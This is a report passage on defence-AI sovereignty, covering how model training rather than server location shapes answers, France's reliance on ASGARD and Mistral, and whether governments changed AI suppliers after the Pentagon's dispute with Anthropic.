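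A German officer might ask Gemini, running in a German military data centre, what a bomb would do to the houses beside a bridge. Germany owns the building, guards the logs and can write the system instructions, but the answer still depends on how Google trained the model. Moving the weights to a German server does not change that training. To get a different answer, the armed forces could try better instructions, ask Google for another version or install a different model.

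France runs its classified AI work on ASGARD, a supercomputer that RSIS describes as designed by the American company Hewlett-Packard and powered by Nvidia chips. France therefore depends on American suppliers when it needs more machines. But an Nvidia chip will run any compatible model, whatever that model refuses, so this dependence gives no American company influence over how the French armed forces' models answer.

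The vendor's nationality therefore matters less than whether the buyer is allowed to modify the weights and has people who can do so without damaging the model. France has an agency and a supercomputer for this work. Luxembourg, which also buys from Mistral, probably relies on Mistral's engineers.

A government is better placed in a dispute if a friendly domestic company owns the model. Mistral needs the French government's business and has publicly renounced any say over how its models are used, so French officials can reasonably expect it to retrain a model when they ask. This political advantage would weaken if Mistral changed owners or its chief executive changed his mind.

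### Has any government changed supplier because of the American dispute?

No defence ministry appears to have publicly cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as its reason for changing supplier. France chose Mistral before the dispute became public. In its June 2026 announcement about essential security interests, France referred to dependence in general and did not name any American company.

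The nearest case is civilian. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reported that month that the French state was barring its officials from tools such as ChatGPT and giving them a French model. Anthropic came up in the interview with the responsible minister, David Amiel, but the reported reason for the ban was to protect sensitive data.

The Microsoft case may worry foreign defence ministries more, because Microsoft, an American company, did withdraw services from a foreign military. Berger predicted in October 2025 that if such cut-offs became common, security agencies might avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. Mensch also warned a French parliamentary inquiry that letting Anthropic's Mythos model scan the army's code for security flaws would create an almost irreversible dependency, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*.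 He sells a competing product, and said Mistral's models could find the same flaws. Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their best models for cybersecurity.
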